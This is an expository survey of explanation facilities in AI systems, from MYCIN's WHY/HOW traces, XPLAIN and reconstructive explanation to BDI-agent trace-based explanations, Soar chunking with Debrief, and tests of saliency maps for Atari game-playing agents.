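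In the dialogue, MYCIN displays question 15, which asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists three facts already established: the gram stain is negative, the organism is a rod, and it is facultative, meaning it can grow with or without oxygen. It then displays the rest of Rule 037. If the patient did *not* acquire the infection in hospital, the category is Enterobacteriaceae with certainty 0.8. The rule also gives a certainty of 0.1 that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

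If the user asks WHY again, the system moves one level up the tree and explains why the category matters. It cites Rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism. Under this rule, because the culture came from a sterile source, an organism that matches a member of the category in certain properties is that member with certainty 0.9.

The user can also move down the tree by typing HOW. When the user asks how MYCIN established that the organism was facultative, the reply cites Rule 027, which gave a certainty of 0.8 to "facultative" and 0.2 to "anaerobic". When the user asks the same about the gram stain, the reply is "You said so", with the number of the question the user had answered.

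These replies come from recorded steps, as the argument from execution traces requires, but they don't always give the whole step. The first reply lists "facultative" as an established fact, and the user learns only from the later HOW that its certainty was 0.8. The first reply may also have left out a condition. In another published dialogue, Rule 037 fails at its first clause, "the category of the organism is not known", which doesn't appear here. Either the rule changed between the two dialogues or the display omitted the clause.

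The facility did better when a conclusion had several sources. In one consultation, the user had identified the organism as *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules raised the total to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74. When the user asked for the basis of this identification, MYCIN listed the user's answer and all three rules with the running totals. It could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. For streptococcus, it cited the only rule that could have led to that identification and showed that the rule had failed because it required the organism to be a coccus.

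### Routines that described the interpreter

The explanation program could read MYCIN's rules but not the code of the interpreter that applied them, so the programmers wrote what they knew about the interpreter into routines called "specialists", each of which answered one type of question. Some explanations were therefore correct only as long as the routines and the interpreter agreed.

For example, a user could ask how MYCIN had used the fact that an organism was facultative. In one dialogue, the reply lists Rule 037 among the rules that *would have* used this fact but failed for another reason. The history tree records only that Rule 037 failed at clause 1. The specialist's programmer knew that the interpreter tests clauses in order and stops when one fails, so the specialist concludes that the rule never used the fact. If another programmer later sped up the interpreter by making it test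 the clause that uses this fact first, the record "failed, clause 1" could still be true, but the specialist's explanation would be false.

Scott and colleagues report no mismatch of this kind, but they also report no test that compared the replies with an independent log of the interpreter. The only evidence that the explanations were faithful is therefore the design and the sample dialogues. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, so nobody could observe whether its explanations stayed faithful over years of real cases and changes to the code. Several formal evaluations supported its diagnostic performance, but a program that diagnoses well can still explain its diagnoses badly.

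Tong, in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, notes that almost all commercial shells, the packages companies used to build expert systems, adopted explanations based on traces. Tong's own translation program, JEMAH, stored a snapshot after every change it made to a sentence. A user could go back to a snapshot, alter a value and restart the translation. JEMAH could therefore answer a "what if" question by running the engine again rather than relying on a programmer's description of what the engine would do.

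### Strategy hidden in the order of clauses

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, later used its rules in GUIDON, a tutoring program for medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) reports his surprise at how little the explanation facility could help a student. MYCIN could answer WHY in only one sense, by identifying which rule needed the information and what that rule drew a conclusion about. Randall Davis, who developed this part of the facility, had already pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer in any other sense.

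Rule 543, which covers patients on corticosteroids, shows what was missing. Its clauses require, in this order, that the infection is meningitis, that only circumstantial evidence is available, that the meningitis is bacterial, and that the patient is receiving corticosteroids. The conclusion gives certainties of 0.4 for *E. coli*, 0.2 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and 0.1 for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Because the interpreter takes clauses in order, it checks whether the patient has meningitis before it checks whether the meningitis is bacterial. Together with some 40 similar rules, this makes MYCIN work from general diagnoses to specific ones. The plan is sensible, but it exists only in the order of the clauses. A student who asks why meningitis comes first can learn that clause 1 precedes clause 3, but not why the clauses are in that order.

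Clauses also served different purposes that MYCIN did not distinguish. Rule 535 checks that the patient is over 17 and then that the patient is an alcoholic. The age clause is there to stop the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, but the display presents it the same way as the medical evidence.

The order in which MYCIN considered possibilities sometimes reflected no strategy. When several rules could settle a goal, the interpreter tried them in numerical order, which the rule writers had not planned. MYCIN considered alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. That is the faithful answer to a student who asks about the order, since a medical reason would be more satisfying but false.

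Clancey's remedy was a new program, NEOMYCIN, which stored the strategy as separate rules called *metarules*. One metarule tells the program to pursue the common causes of a disease, and a later one tells it to pursue any unusual causes. The program could then explain its strategy by naming the tasks and metarules it was following. In an example from Southwick's *Explaining reasoning* (1991), a user asks why it matters whether a patient has been in hospital recently, and the program replies that it is completing the diagnostic picture by looking into past medical history. This describes NEOMYCIN's strategy faithfully but not MYCIN's, because Clancey had to change how the program reasoned before it could give the explanation.

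### Reasons that never entered the rules

Another MYCIN rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. The drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule did not include this reason. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*. A MYCIN rule recommended carbenicillin with a second antibiotic for serious *Pseudomonas* infections but left out the reason, that the two drugs reinforce each other.

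Clancey was right that such rules are hard to learn from, but the omission doesn't make MYCIN's explanations unfaithful. No step in the program dealt with teeth, so it would be false to say that MYCIN weighed the risk to the child's teeth. Physicians may not go through the missing steps either. When Clancey's team asked them to justify rules they followed, they often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken.

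A justification can be useful without being true. Medical students long learned to connect low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited that explanation, but Clancey observes that it still helps students remember the rule.

Clancey also wrote a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection. For the alcoholism rule, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. A student can learn from this why the rule makes sense, but MYCIN had not used any of these steps to reach its conclusions.

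### XPLAIN and the record of how a program was written

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) tried to record the reasons behind a program while it was being written. He started from an existing program for advising physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic one. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to run it and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a value, which a translation of the code could explain, but others wanted medical reasons. When one asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout explained that the patient was due to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The code did not contain this explanation. The trials were informal, and he did not formally analyse the results.

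The old program generated its explanations from its code and execution trace. Swartout preferred this to *canned text*, explanations that a programmer writes in advance, because someone can change the code and forget to change the text. But explanations translated from code include the program's bookkeeping. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, the old explanation listed the program's steps of adding the condition to one list, removing it from another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but never plainly stated that the program was going to lower the dose.

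XPLAIN avoided both problems by having a program, the Writer, produce the new digitalis advisor from two stores of knowledge. The *domain model* held medical facts. For example, low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous rhythm. The *domain principles* held general methods. One was to reduce the dose of a drug if the patient had a finding that adds to a dangerous effect of that drug, and otherwise to maintain the dose.

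The Writer compared this principle with the model and found two matches, low potassium and high calcium. It wrote a check for each and recorded in a *refinement structure* how every step followed from a more general goal. When the finished advisor asked for the patient's potassium level and the user typed "why?", the explanation routines looked up the current step in this record. They replied that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may cause fibrillation, so the program lowers the dose if potassium is low. When the user typed "why?" after the old program asked for the calcium level, it only listed its goals, from beginning therapy down to checking sensitivity to calcium.

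An XPLAIN explanation is faithful to the way the program was derived. When the advisor runs, it checks the potassium level and adjusts the dose without reasoning about automaticity. The Writer used the fact about automaticity when it produced that check, and the refinement structure proves this, provided nobody has since edited the code by hand. The refinement structure can't show that the medical facts are true. It also can't justify every number, because XPLAIN prompted the developer for constants when causal links needed numerical weights.

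In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) later questioned whether a rule has a single justification to record. He had thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now called it a *design rationale* and argued that people can produce any number of rationalizations for or against a rule as circumstances change. A useful justification would explain what went wrong when people used the previous version. He also regretted labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", since it contained the team's representations of what three doctors knew.

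Under this view, the account of tetracycline and teeth is an after-the-fact rationale. It may be medically sound, but it can't show what the rule's author was thinking, because MYCIN kept no record of why anyone wrote the rule. XPLAIN's record is stronger evidence because the Writer recorded its steps as it took them. But the record covers only those steps, and doesn't explain why the developers chose the facts and principles they did.

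### Explanations that depart from the reasoning on purpose

A complete trace can be too long to read, so designers looked for ways to shorten it. TEIRESIAS, which Davis built to work with MYCIN's rules, used each rule's certainty factor to estimate how informative it would be to the user. A rule with certainty 1 is often a definition that the user already knows. The program took the negative logarithm of the certainty factor, which is 0 for a certainty of 1 and rises as certainty falls, and the user set a threshold. Southwick writes that the program left out rules above the threshold, but this must be a slip for "below", since leaving out the rules above it would remove the uncertain rules and keep the definitions.

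In one MYCIN consultation, repeated WHY questions lead through three rules. Under the first two, which both have certainty 1, a patient who is not a compromised host (someone with weakened defences) is not immunosuppressed, and a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. The third is the steroids rule, whose highest certainty is 0.4. A filter like the one in TEIRESIAS could drop the first two rules and keep the third. The remaining step would be true, but the user could no longer see how a question about weakened defences related to steroids.

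Wallis and Shortliffe went further, with a prototype that could replace several steps of reasoning with one. In their example, a chain of seven rules leads from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones. For a user with little expertise, the program reduced the chain to two statements: the overactive gland causes high blood calcium, and high blood calcium causes kidney stones. Neither statement is a rule in the program, but each correctly summarizes several rules. However, the short version doesn't show that the least certain step has a certainty of only 0.5.

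Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, dropped the requirement that an explanation follow the trace. They argued that traces are better suited to the engineers who maintain a system than to its users, and that a good explanation often has to reorganize the reasoning substantially and add information. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem for a program to solve. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguished the *line of reasoning*, which the expert system followed, from the *line of explanation*, which the explanation program builds by finding plausible connections between parts of that reasoning. If the original method is too complicated for a user, the program can substitute a simpler one.

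Wick defends this by arguing that human experts also reconstruct their explanations from partial memories and textbook knowledge, because they often can't remember the details of how they solved a problem. He suggests that this freedom may be partly why human explanations are good. But it also makes those explanations uncertain evidence of how the expert reached the answer.

Kühn and Birk, in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, applied the approach to plans for machining parts on a lathe. Their tool constructs lines of reasoning that may justify whichever part of the plan the user questions, without relying on the planner's trace. This may be enough for a machinist who wants to know whether a cut is sensible, but an engineer trying to find out why the planner chose a bad cut needs the trace, because the planner may never have used the reasons the tool supplies.

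Wick's distinction between *world explanations* and *decision explanations* could prevent this confusion. A world explanation describes how something such as the heart works, while a decision explanation describes the steps that led to a solution. A reconstruction can be an accurate world explanation even if the system never used it, but presenting it as a decision explanation would mislead the user. The risk is greatest when the system has reached a correct answer through a faulty rule, because a sound reconstruction would hide the fault.

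Wick also saw a way to use the gap between the two lines to find faults. If an expert system has learned a rule from experience, a separate program can try to justify it and may discover exceptions that the learning process missed. If the program finds a good justification, engineers have more reason to trust the rule, but they still must check the trace to see whether the system used it in a particular case.

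## Goal-driven agents that explain their actions from execution records

MYCIN and XPLAIN gave advice and left the action to a physician. A robot that acts on its own must cope with a world that changes while it works. It may drop a plan halfway through, switch to another, or do the same thing twice for different reasons. Some programmers build such robots as belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A program can then explain an action by looking up the beliefs, goals and plans that led to it, without the kind of reconstruction that Wick proposed.

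### How a BDI agent chooses an action

The programmer of a BDI agent writes a library of plans. As Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) explain in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, each plan has three parts. The *trigger* is the event the plan responds to, usually a new goal or a change in the agent's beliefs. The *context condition* must be true before the agent can use the plan. The *body* is a sequence of actions and subgoals. When an event occurs, the interpreter (the agent's inference engine) finds the *applicable* plans, which are those with a matching trigger and a context condition that follows from the agent's current beliefs. It picks one, which becomes an intention, and starts on its body. When it reaches a subgoal, it treats the subgoal as a new event and chooses a plan for it in the same way.

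Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, reduce a BDI agent's execution to a repeated cycle of perceiving, selecting a plan and executing it. They print the full trace of an imaginary Mars rover. The rover initially believes that it is at its starting point, that the terrain is safe, and that someone has asked for a sample. A plan that applies when a sample has been requested gives the rover the goal of reaching the sample site. On the next cycle, the plan for leaving the start becomes applicable, and the rover drives to a waypoint. Over two more cycles, it reaches the site and drills. Each row of the trace lists the rover's beliefs, selected plan and action at that time, so anyone can look up why it left the start.

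The plan that drives the rover to the waypoint also adds the belief "at waypoint" without requiring a sensor to confirm it. If the wheels slipped and the rover stopped short, the belief would be false, but the trace would still correctly show that the rover acted on it.

### Six reasons for fetching a staff card

A *goal-plan tree* shows a plan library as a hierarchy in which the leaves are actions and every other node is a goal. Some goals require all the steps below them, either in a fixed order or in any order. Others require only one of the options below them. The agent may choose freely among the available options or take the first available one in a fixed order. In some cases the options exclude each other, so at most one is available at a time.

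The standard example comes from Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?* An office agent can get coffee in three ways:

- Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available. The agent gets a card (its own, or a colleague's), goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee, which is free but poor.
- Office coffee, if Ann is in her office. The agent goes there, gets a pod and makes the coffee, which is free and decent.
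- Shop coffee, if the agent has money. The agent goes to the shop, pays and gets the coffee, which is good but expensive.

One day the agent has money and its own card, a colleague's card is also available, and Ann is out. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A user asks why it got its own card.

The algorithm in Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* starts at the action being explained and works up the goal tree, collecting desires (the goals above the action), beliefs and valuings. It leaves out goals that only offer a choice, because "I wanted coffee" is less informative than "I wanted kitchen coffee".

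The beliefs include the conditions that had to hold for the agent to reach and perform the action, and those whose failure ruled out other options. The algorithm drops any condition that an earlier step brought about. For example, an agent that buys coffee doesn't have to explain that it was at the shop, since going there was part of the plan.

The algorithm adds valuings only where the agent chooses freely. Each valuing states that the agent preferred the option it took to another that was available. If the agent takes options in a fixed order, the explanation includes the failed conditions of the earlier options but no valuings. If the options exclude each other, the explanation includes neither.

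For the staff card, the result is six factors:

- Desire: to get kitchen coffee.
- Beliefs: the agent has its own card, a staff card is available, and Ann is not in her office.
- Valuings: the agent prefers its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user instead asks why the agent got its own card *rather than a colleague's*, the algorithm removes the goal of getting kitchen coffee, because that goal lies above both actions and can't explain the choice between them. It also removes the factors about Ann, the shop and the general availability of cards. The two remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred that card to a colleague's.

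How many factors the explanation leaves out depends on the alternative. If the user asks why the agent got its card rather than setting off for the shop, the same rules keep all six factors, because the two actions share only the top goal. If the user doesn't name an alternative, the algorithm can find every action that might have replaced the real one and combine the answers, which in this example also gives all six factors.

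To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are in general, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, up to five levels, and two to five branches per goal, much like a published 22-node tree. For every action in every tree, a program constructed a run in which the agent took that action, then compared the full explanation with the contrastive ones. The median length of the contrastive explanations stopped growing once the full explanation had more than ten factors. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones on trees for an elevator controller and a logistics task.

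This is good evidence that contrastive explanations stay short as trees grow, though people surveyed in the same paper did not always prefer them. It is not evidence that the explanations are faithful, because no agent made a decision in the test. The program picked an action and then set the conditions to fit it.

Wang and colleagues also address which actions a robot should explain. In their example, a user asks a kitchen robot to load the cups on the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it first goes to the dishwasher and opens it. For each action, their algorithm stores a set of actions that the user would expect next. If the robot's next action isn't in the set, the robot explains it by citing the context conditions of its current plans, and adds the action to the set. This saves the user from hearing about every step. But the algorithm would not offer an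 explanation when the robot does what the user expects for a bad reason.

### Reading the run instead of the plan

The coffee tree is a template that represents what the agent can do, but not when or how often the agent did it. This is a problem when plans repeat or call themselves, as many do.

Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues therefore compute explanations from plan *instances* in their 2026 framework, *AgentSpeaX*. An instance is one use of a plan, with its details filled in and a time attached. They apply the framework to Jason, a widely used interpreter for BDI programs. As the agent runs, it sends its actions, goals and beliefs to a separate explainer program, which builds the trace. The user asks about an action at a particular time. If the trace doesn't contain it, the answer is that the agent didn't do it then.

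Their case study is a cleaning robot whose goal is to check a series of locations, or slots. If the current slot has no garbage, the robot's plan is to move to the next one and then adopt the same goal again. If there is garbage, another plan makes the robot pick it up and carry it to the bin. At time 1 the robot moves to the next slot, and at time 2 it picks up garbage.

When the user asks why the robot picked up the garbage at time 2, the answer includes two beliefs, that there was no garbage at time 1 and that there was garbage at time 2. It includes the time-1 belief because the goal the robot was pursuing at time 2 was a step in the plan it had adopted at time 1. Without times, the explanation would give both "there was garbage here" and "there was no garbage here" as reasons for the same action. The times let the user see that the robot found nothing, moved on, checked again and found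 garbage.

The answer is still wordy. It contains five desires, and the presence of garbage appears twice, as the condition of the plan that ran and as the reason the empty-slot plan didn't apply.

Winikoff and colleagues state what the method assumes:

- The trace contains the agent's beliefs, plan instances and steps, all with times.
- Each step belongs to only one plan instance. Where the same step would appear in several, the programmer has to give the copies different names.
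- The explainer uses the preconditions and effects of an action only if someone has stated them. It ignores *internal actions*, which run inside the agent's own software, if they have no stated model, unless their effects appear in the trace.
- The explainer can follow simple rules that derive one belief from others, such as "a room with debris in it is dirty". It doesn't trace recursive rules, rules that depend on the absence of a fact, or rules with several possible derivations.

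They argue that these limits can make an explanation longer or less detailed but never incorrect. That is fair for each statement taken separately if the trace is accurate, but the omissions can still mislead. Suppose the cleaning robot's plan calls an internal action that ranks the bins by fullness, and the robot then walks past the nearest bin to a farther one. An explanation that cites the garbage and the goal of disposing of it, but not the ranking, would be true but omit the step that determined where the robot went.

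The framework also handles only some of the plans triggered by a change of belief, because explaining such a plan requires a link back to whatever changed the belief. Robots that react to their surroundings rely heavily on these plans.

The explainer works, but for the case study, Winikoff and colleagues translated the robot's run into the explainer's format by hand. *The Secret Life of Traces*, by Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, discusses existing software that records Jason runs automatically, but nobody had yet written the filter to connect that software to the explainer. The case study therefore supports the rules for building explanations, but it doesn't test whether an automatic record of a real run would be complete enough for those rules.

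### Preferences inferred from choices

The beliefs and goals in these explanations come from the record, but the valuings may not. The coffee tree contains no preference for the agent's own card. The algorithm infers one because the agent didn't take a colleague's card that was available. The user is then told that the agent took its own card because it preferred that card, when the only evidence for the preference is that the agent took it.

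Such an inference can be false. In Dennis and Oren's language, the interpreter picks at random among applicable plans of equal priority. If the coffee agent worked that way and gave both cards the same priority, the faithful answer would be that it picked one at random.

By default, Jason takes the first applicable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. AgentSpeaX therefore leaves valuings out of Jason explanations unless it has separate information about preferences. The faithful reason is then that the plan was the first applicable one in the file, much as MYCIN considered alcoholism before steroids because of how its rules were numbered. The programmer may have put the better plan first, but the trace can't show that.

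A failed condition doesn't show what the agent would have done if the condition had held. Ann's absence ruled out office coffee, but the agent might have chosen the kitchen even if she had been in. An engineer could find out by adding "Ann is in her office" to a copy of the agent's beliefs and running the choice again.

A better solution is to make preferences part of the decision. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* notes that designers can add each option's effects on the agent's values to the tree, which would allow more precise explanations. *No Pizza for You*, by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, uses values to select the plan. If the interpreter compares stored values and takes the highest-scoring option, the trace can include that comparison, and the preference helped produce the action. Values that a designer adds only for the explainer would be another guess about why the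 agent made its choice.

In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko report a survey in which participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings. When an explainer infers the valuings, the most appealing part of the explanation is therefore also the part with the least support in the trace.

### Rules that learning has compiled

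A symbolic agent can also lose its reasons when it learns. Soar is a long-established architecture for building agents out of rules. When a Soar agent's rules don't settle what to do next, it sets up a subgoal and works on the problem there. The Soar manual chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning* describes how *chunking* then turns the result into a new rule, or *chunk*, that leads directly from the original situation to the answer. In a similar situation later, the chunk fires in a single step, which for some agents replaces hundreds of rule firings. Chunking is off by default.

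When the agent later uses the chunk, the trace contains only the chunk. The trace is faithful, because the agent didn't repeat the original reasoning, but it no longer shows why the answer follows from the situation. To recover that reasoning, a developer can use Soar's *explain* command to browse the rule firings that produced the chunk. This is similar to XPLAIN's record of how it wrote a program. In one example from a block-moving agent, a chunk with 14 conditions summarizes five firings. Recording is off by default, so a developer who didn't enable it in time may have only the chunk to examine.

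Chunking can also drop a condition that mattered. Soar's designers originally assumed that an agent's preferences among its options only made its search faster, so chunks could leave them out. The manual gives a counterexample in which a rule marks one option as the worst, to be used only when all the others have failed, and the answer it produces is right only in that case. The chunk won't include the condition that the others failed, so it may fire in a situation where the original reasoning would have chosen something else.

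A trace would still correctly show that the chunk and its conditions caused the action, but a developer would be mistaken to read the chunk as a summary of the earlier reasoning. To prevent this, Soar can trace the preferences needed to select an option and add their conditions to the chunk.

Learning doesn't always make the rules less informative. On the same arithmetic task, Soar 9.4 learned 1,263 rules of a certain kind, and Soar 9.6 learned eight. One of the older rules applies to a subtraction column with 0 on top and 7 below. Its newer counterpart applies whenever the top digit is smaller than the bottom one, which is the reason for borrowing from the next column.

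Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, presented Debrief, a program that explained a Soar agent's decisions without reading its rules. Soar deliberately prevents an agent from inspecting its own rules, to reflect how hard people find it to examine their own memory processes. The agent flew a simulated fighter aircraft, and more than 6,000 rules fired in a typical run. Debrief recorded the agent's important decisions and the changes in its working memory instead of storing every rule firing.

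When a user asked why the agent had started using its weapons, Debrief restored the situation, disconnected the agent from the flight simulator and ran the decision again. After checking that the agent made the same choice, it removed facts one at a time, rerunning the decision each time. If the agent did something else, the missing fact had been important. Debrief needed seven reruns to establish that the other aircraft mattered and to identify which of its properties did, including that it was known to be hostile and that the rules of engagement permitted an attack.

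Because the reruns use the agent's real rules, they show what made a difference to the decision even when learning has compressed the steps. But Johnson warns that Debrief may not detect a reason that depends on something being absent, unless the developer represents the absence with an explicit value such as "unknown". Removing facts one at a time would also miss both of the speeding car's reasons to brake, because each is sufficient and the car still brakes when Debrief removes the other.

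Debrief also saves its findings as chunks and applies them to similar decisions later. This makes it faster, but a later explanation may then depend on an old experiment, and could be out of date if someone has changed the agent's rules since. US Naval Reserve fighter pilots found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's behaviour, but they had no independent record of the rule firings to compare the explanations with.

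### Beliefs and plans that come from neural networks

Like the delivery robot's trace, a BDI agent's trace records a belief that came from a neural network but doesn't explain it. Plans can come from a neural network too. Winikoff and colleagues note that using language models to plan makes BDI agents more adaptable but may make their behaviour harder to trace, because the generated plans lack a stable symbolic structure. Suppose a robot gets a plan for cleaning up a spill from a language model, and the plan begins with closing the door. The trace will show that the robot closed the door because that was the plan's first step, but any reason for putting that step first lies in the language model.

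If a language model writes a plan for the situation at hand, it makes much of the decision, and the BDI interpreter mostly carries it out. A complete trace of the interpreter then covers only a small part of what produced the action. A human programmer's reasons are also missing from the trace, but a programmer writes the plan before the robot meets the situation, and the robot still has to decide whether the plan applies.

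### Explaining at several levels, and comparing traces

Even a complete trace may be unreadable to anyone but a programmer. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn logs of Jason agents into narratives at three levels of detail. The implementation level, for developers, includes events such as selecting a plan or suspending an intention. The design level, for software architects, reduces these to beliefs, goals and intentions. The domain level, for end users, would describe what the system does in terms of its requirements, but the prototype doesn't include it.

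An explanation at each level consists of the earlier events that caused the one in question, and the designer defines what counts as a cause. In a short paper with the same title, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) define the cause of an event at the implementation level as the closest goal in the same intention. At the design level, a new intention causes an action, and a new goal causes an intention. These links are reasonable because they follow how a BDI interpreter works. But an explanation that stops at the closest goal leaves out the belief that made the agent choose one plan over another, even if that belief is in the log.

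Yan and colleagues suggest extending the framework to agents that run on language models. A Jason agent's log contains an event for each new goal because the interpreter creates the goals. A language model has no component that does this, so a program would have to infer the goals from the model's behaviour or text, and the narrative would become a post hoc explanation.

Dennis and Oren deal with long traces by focusing the discussion on where the user disagrees with the agent. The agent and the user each start with a trace, and the user's trace describes what they think happened. They reveal parts of their traces to each other until they find where the two diverge or establish that they agree. For instance, an operator may expect the rover to drill, but it has stopped at the waypoint. If the operator's trace includes the rover's belief that the terrain is safe and the rover's own trace doesn't,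 they can discuss that difference and skip everything the traces share. The dialogue finds differences in plans or priorities in the same way.

Finding the difference doesn't show who is right, since the terrain may have been safe and the rover's sensors wrong. The method also requires the user to have a fairly definite idea of the program, because otherwise they have no trace to compare. Dennis and Oren leave the wording of the dialogue to other work, and they expect that adapting the method to full-scale BDI languages will be difficult.

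### A symbolic executive above learned parts

These methods do not explain a system's neural components. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes restricting what those components decide. Neural networks do narrow jobs such as classifying images, and a BDI agent makes the high-level decisions. The agent and an explainer together form the *central executive*. All the system's information passes through it, though other components may communicate directly as long as the executive gets a copy. This design satisfies the premises behind explanation from traces, because no unrecorded component can make an executive decision.

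Their worked example is a wheeled rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. It visits a series of waypoints and measures the radiation at each, to check the condition of steel drums that hold low-level waste. It has to keep a set distance from the drums and avoid areas of high radiation if it can.

On the way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, the rover detects an obstacle and goes to Waypoint C instead. The operator asks why it went to C rather than B. The explainer finds the sensor data, the resulting belief and the change of plan, and replies that there is an obstacle on the way to B and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. It could also show a picture of the obstacle so that the operator can check the belief. The reply explains well why the rover gave up on B, but not why it picked C over any other waypoint.

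An inspector can also ask about something the rover hasn't done, such as why it can't go to Waypoint X. The explainer runs the instruction through the agent without moving the rover. The agent rejects the plan under its rules, and the explainer reports that X is closer to a drum than the rover is allowed to go. This tests the real decision-making program, though only in one situation at a time.

Model checking can cover the rest. For agents written in the BDI language Gwendolen, a tool called AJPF exhaustively checks the program the agent will run, rather than a separate model of it. It checks properties of the agent's beliefs and choices. For example, it could prove that the rover never chooses to approach a drum it believes is too close, but not that the rover never gets too close, because the map or the sensors might be wrong.

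Luckcuck and colleagues describe a design they had not yet built, so there is no evidence of how it performs in a waste store. Its value for explanation would depend on how much of each decision the BDI agent makes. When the agent chooses between waypoints, it weighs goals, distances and safety rules, and the trace would contain most of the factors behind its choice. The trace would omit most of those factors when the agent stops for an obstacle, because it then applies a single rule to a classifier's output.

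## Controlled tests of explanations fitted to neural policies

To explain a neural policy from outside, researchers usually use a saliency map for one decision or a surrogate tree for the whole policy. They test the explanation by changing something, using the explanation to predict how the policy should respond, and running the policy again. Most of these experiments use video games because researchers can edit a game and replay it thousands of times.

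### Computing a saliency map for a game-playing agent

An agent that plays Atari games typically receives the last few screens as images, and its network scores each available action. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested three ways of working out which parts of the screen affect those scores.

*Jacobian saliency* measures how fast the score of an action changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter:

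$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial f_a(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $x$ is the image, $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, and $f_a(x)$ is the network's score for action $a$. Pixels with a large $S_i$ appear bright on the map.

*Perturbation saliency* blurs a small patch of the screen, reruns the network and records how much the scores change. Repeating this for patches across the screen produces the map. *Object saliency* finds whole objects by matching the screen against stored pictures, paints one out in the background colour and reruns the network. If the value of moving up in Pong is 3.0 on the original screen and 1.8 with the ball painted out, the ball has a saliency of 1.2.

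All three methods change pixels without changing the game. Patches of the screen never blur in a real game of Breakout, so the network wasn't trained on such images, and its output for them may mean little. Even when the output is sound, the map shows only that certain pixels affect a score. Any further claim, such as that the agent is aiming at something, is the viewer's interpretation.

### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

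Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers to see how researchers used saliency maps, and in 11 of them found 46 claims that relied on a map to explain an agent's behaviour. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed what it had learned. Only three claims came with further evidence. For one, researchers suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorized its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it.

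Most of the other claims were stories that fitted the saliency maps. When the bright area in a racing game moved from the cars to the counter just before the agent reached its target, the researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates" in advance. Others wrote that a submarine agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could show this claim to be false.

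They recommend stating each claim so that a test could show it to be false. The claim should say that a certain object is salient, that the agent has therefore learned to represent a certain thing, and that this representation produces a certain behaviour. They then test the claim by changing the state of the game instead of the pixels. Their tool, ToyBox, is a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. The game draws the new screen, so the network always receives an image that the game could produce. They trained one agent on Breakout and another on Amidar, and applied all three saliency methods.

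In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Agents that play it well are famously said to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball into it to reach the bricks at the top. The saliency map for one frame strongly highlighted the tunnel, which seems to support this explanation. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues slid the whole wall sideways. It faded when they moved the wall left and grew stronger when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the pattern. The saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was. But they measured only the saliency map, not the agent's shots, so the agent might still have sent the ball through a tunnel in a new place.

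In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: fixing it at one number, making it count down from 3,000, resetting it to zero every few steps, or replacing it with random numbers every few steps. All four changed how much reward the agent earned over the first 1,000 steps, usually because it died early, so the score did matter, as the saliency maps had suggested. But the score's saliency followed nearly the same course in every version, so a viewer could hardly have used the maps to tell a normal run from one in which the altered score was ruining the agent's play. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in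 object saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274.

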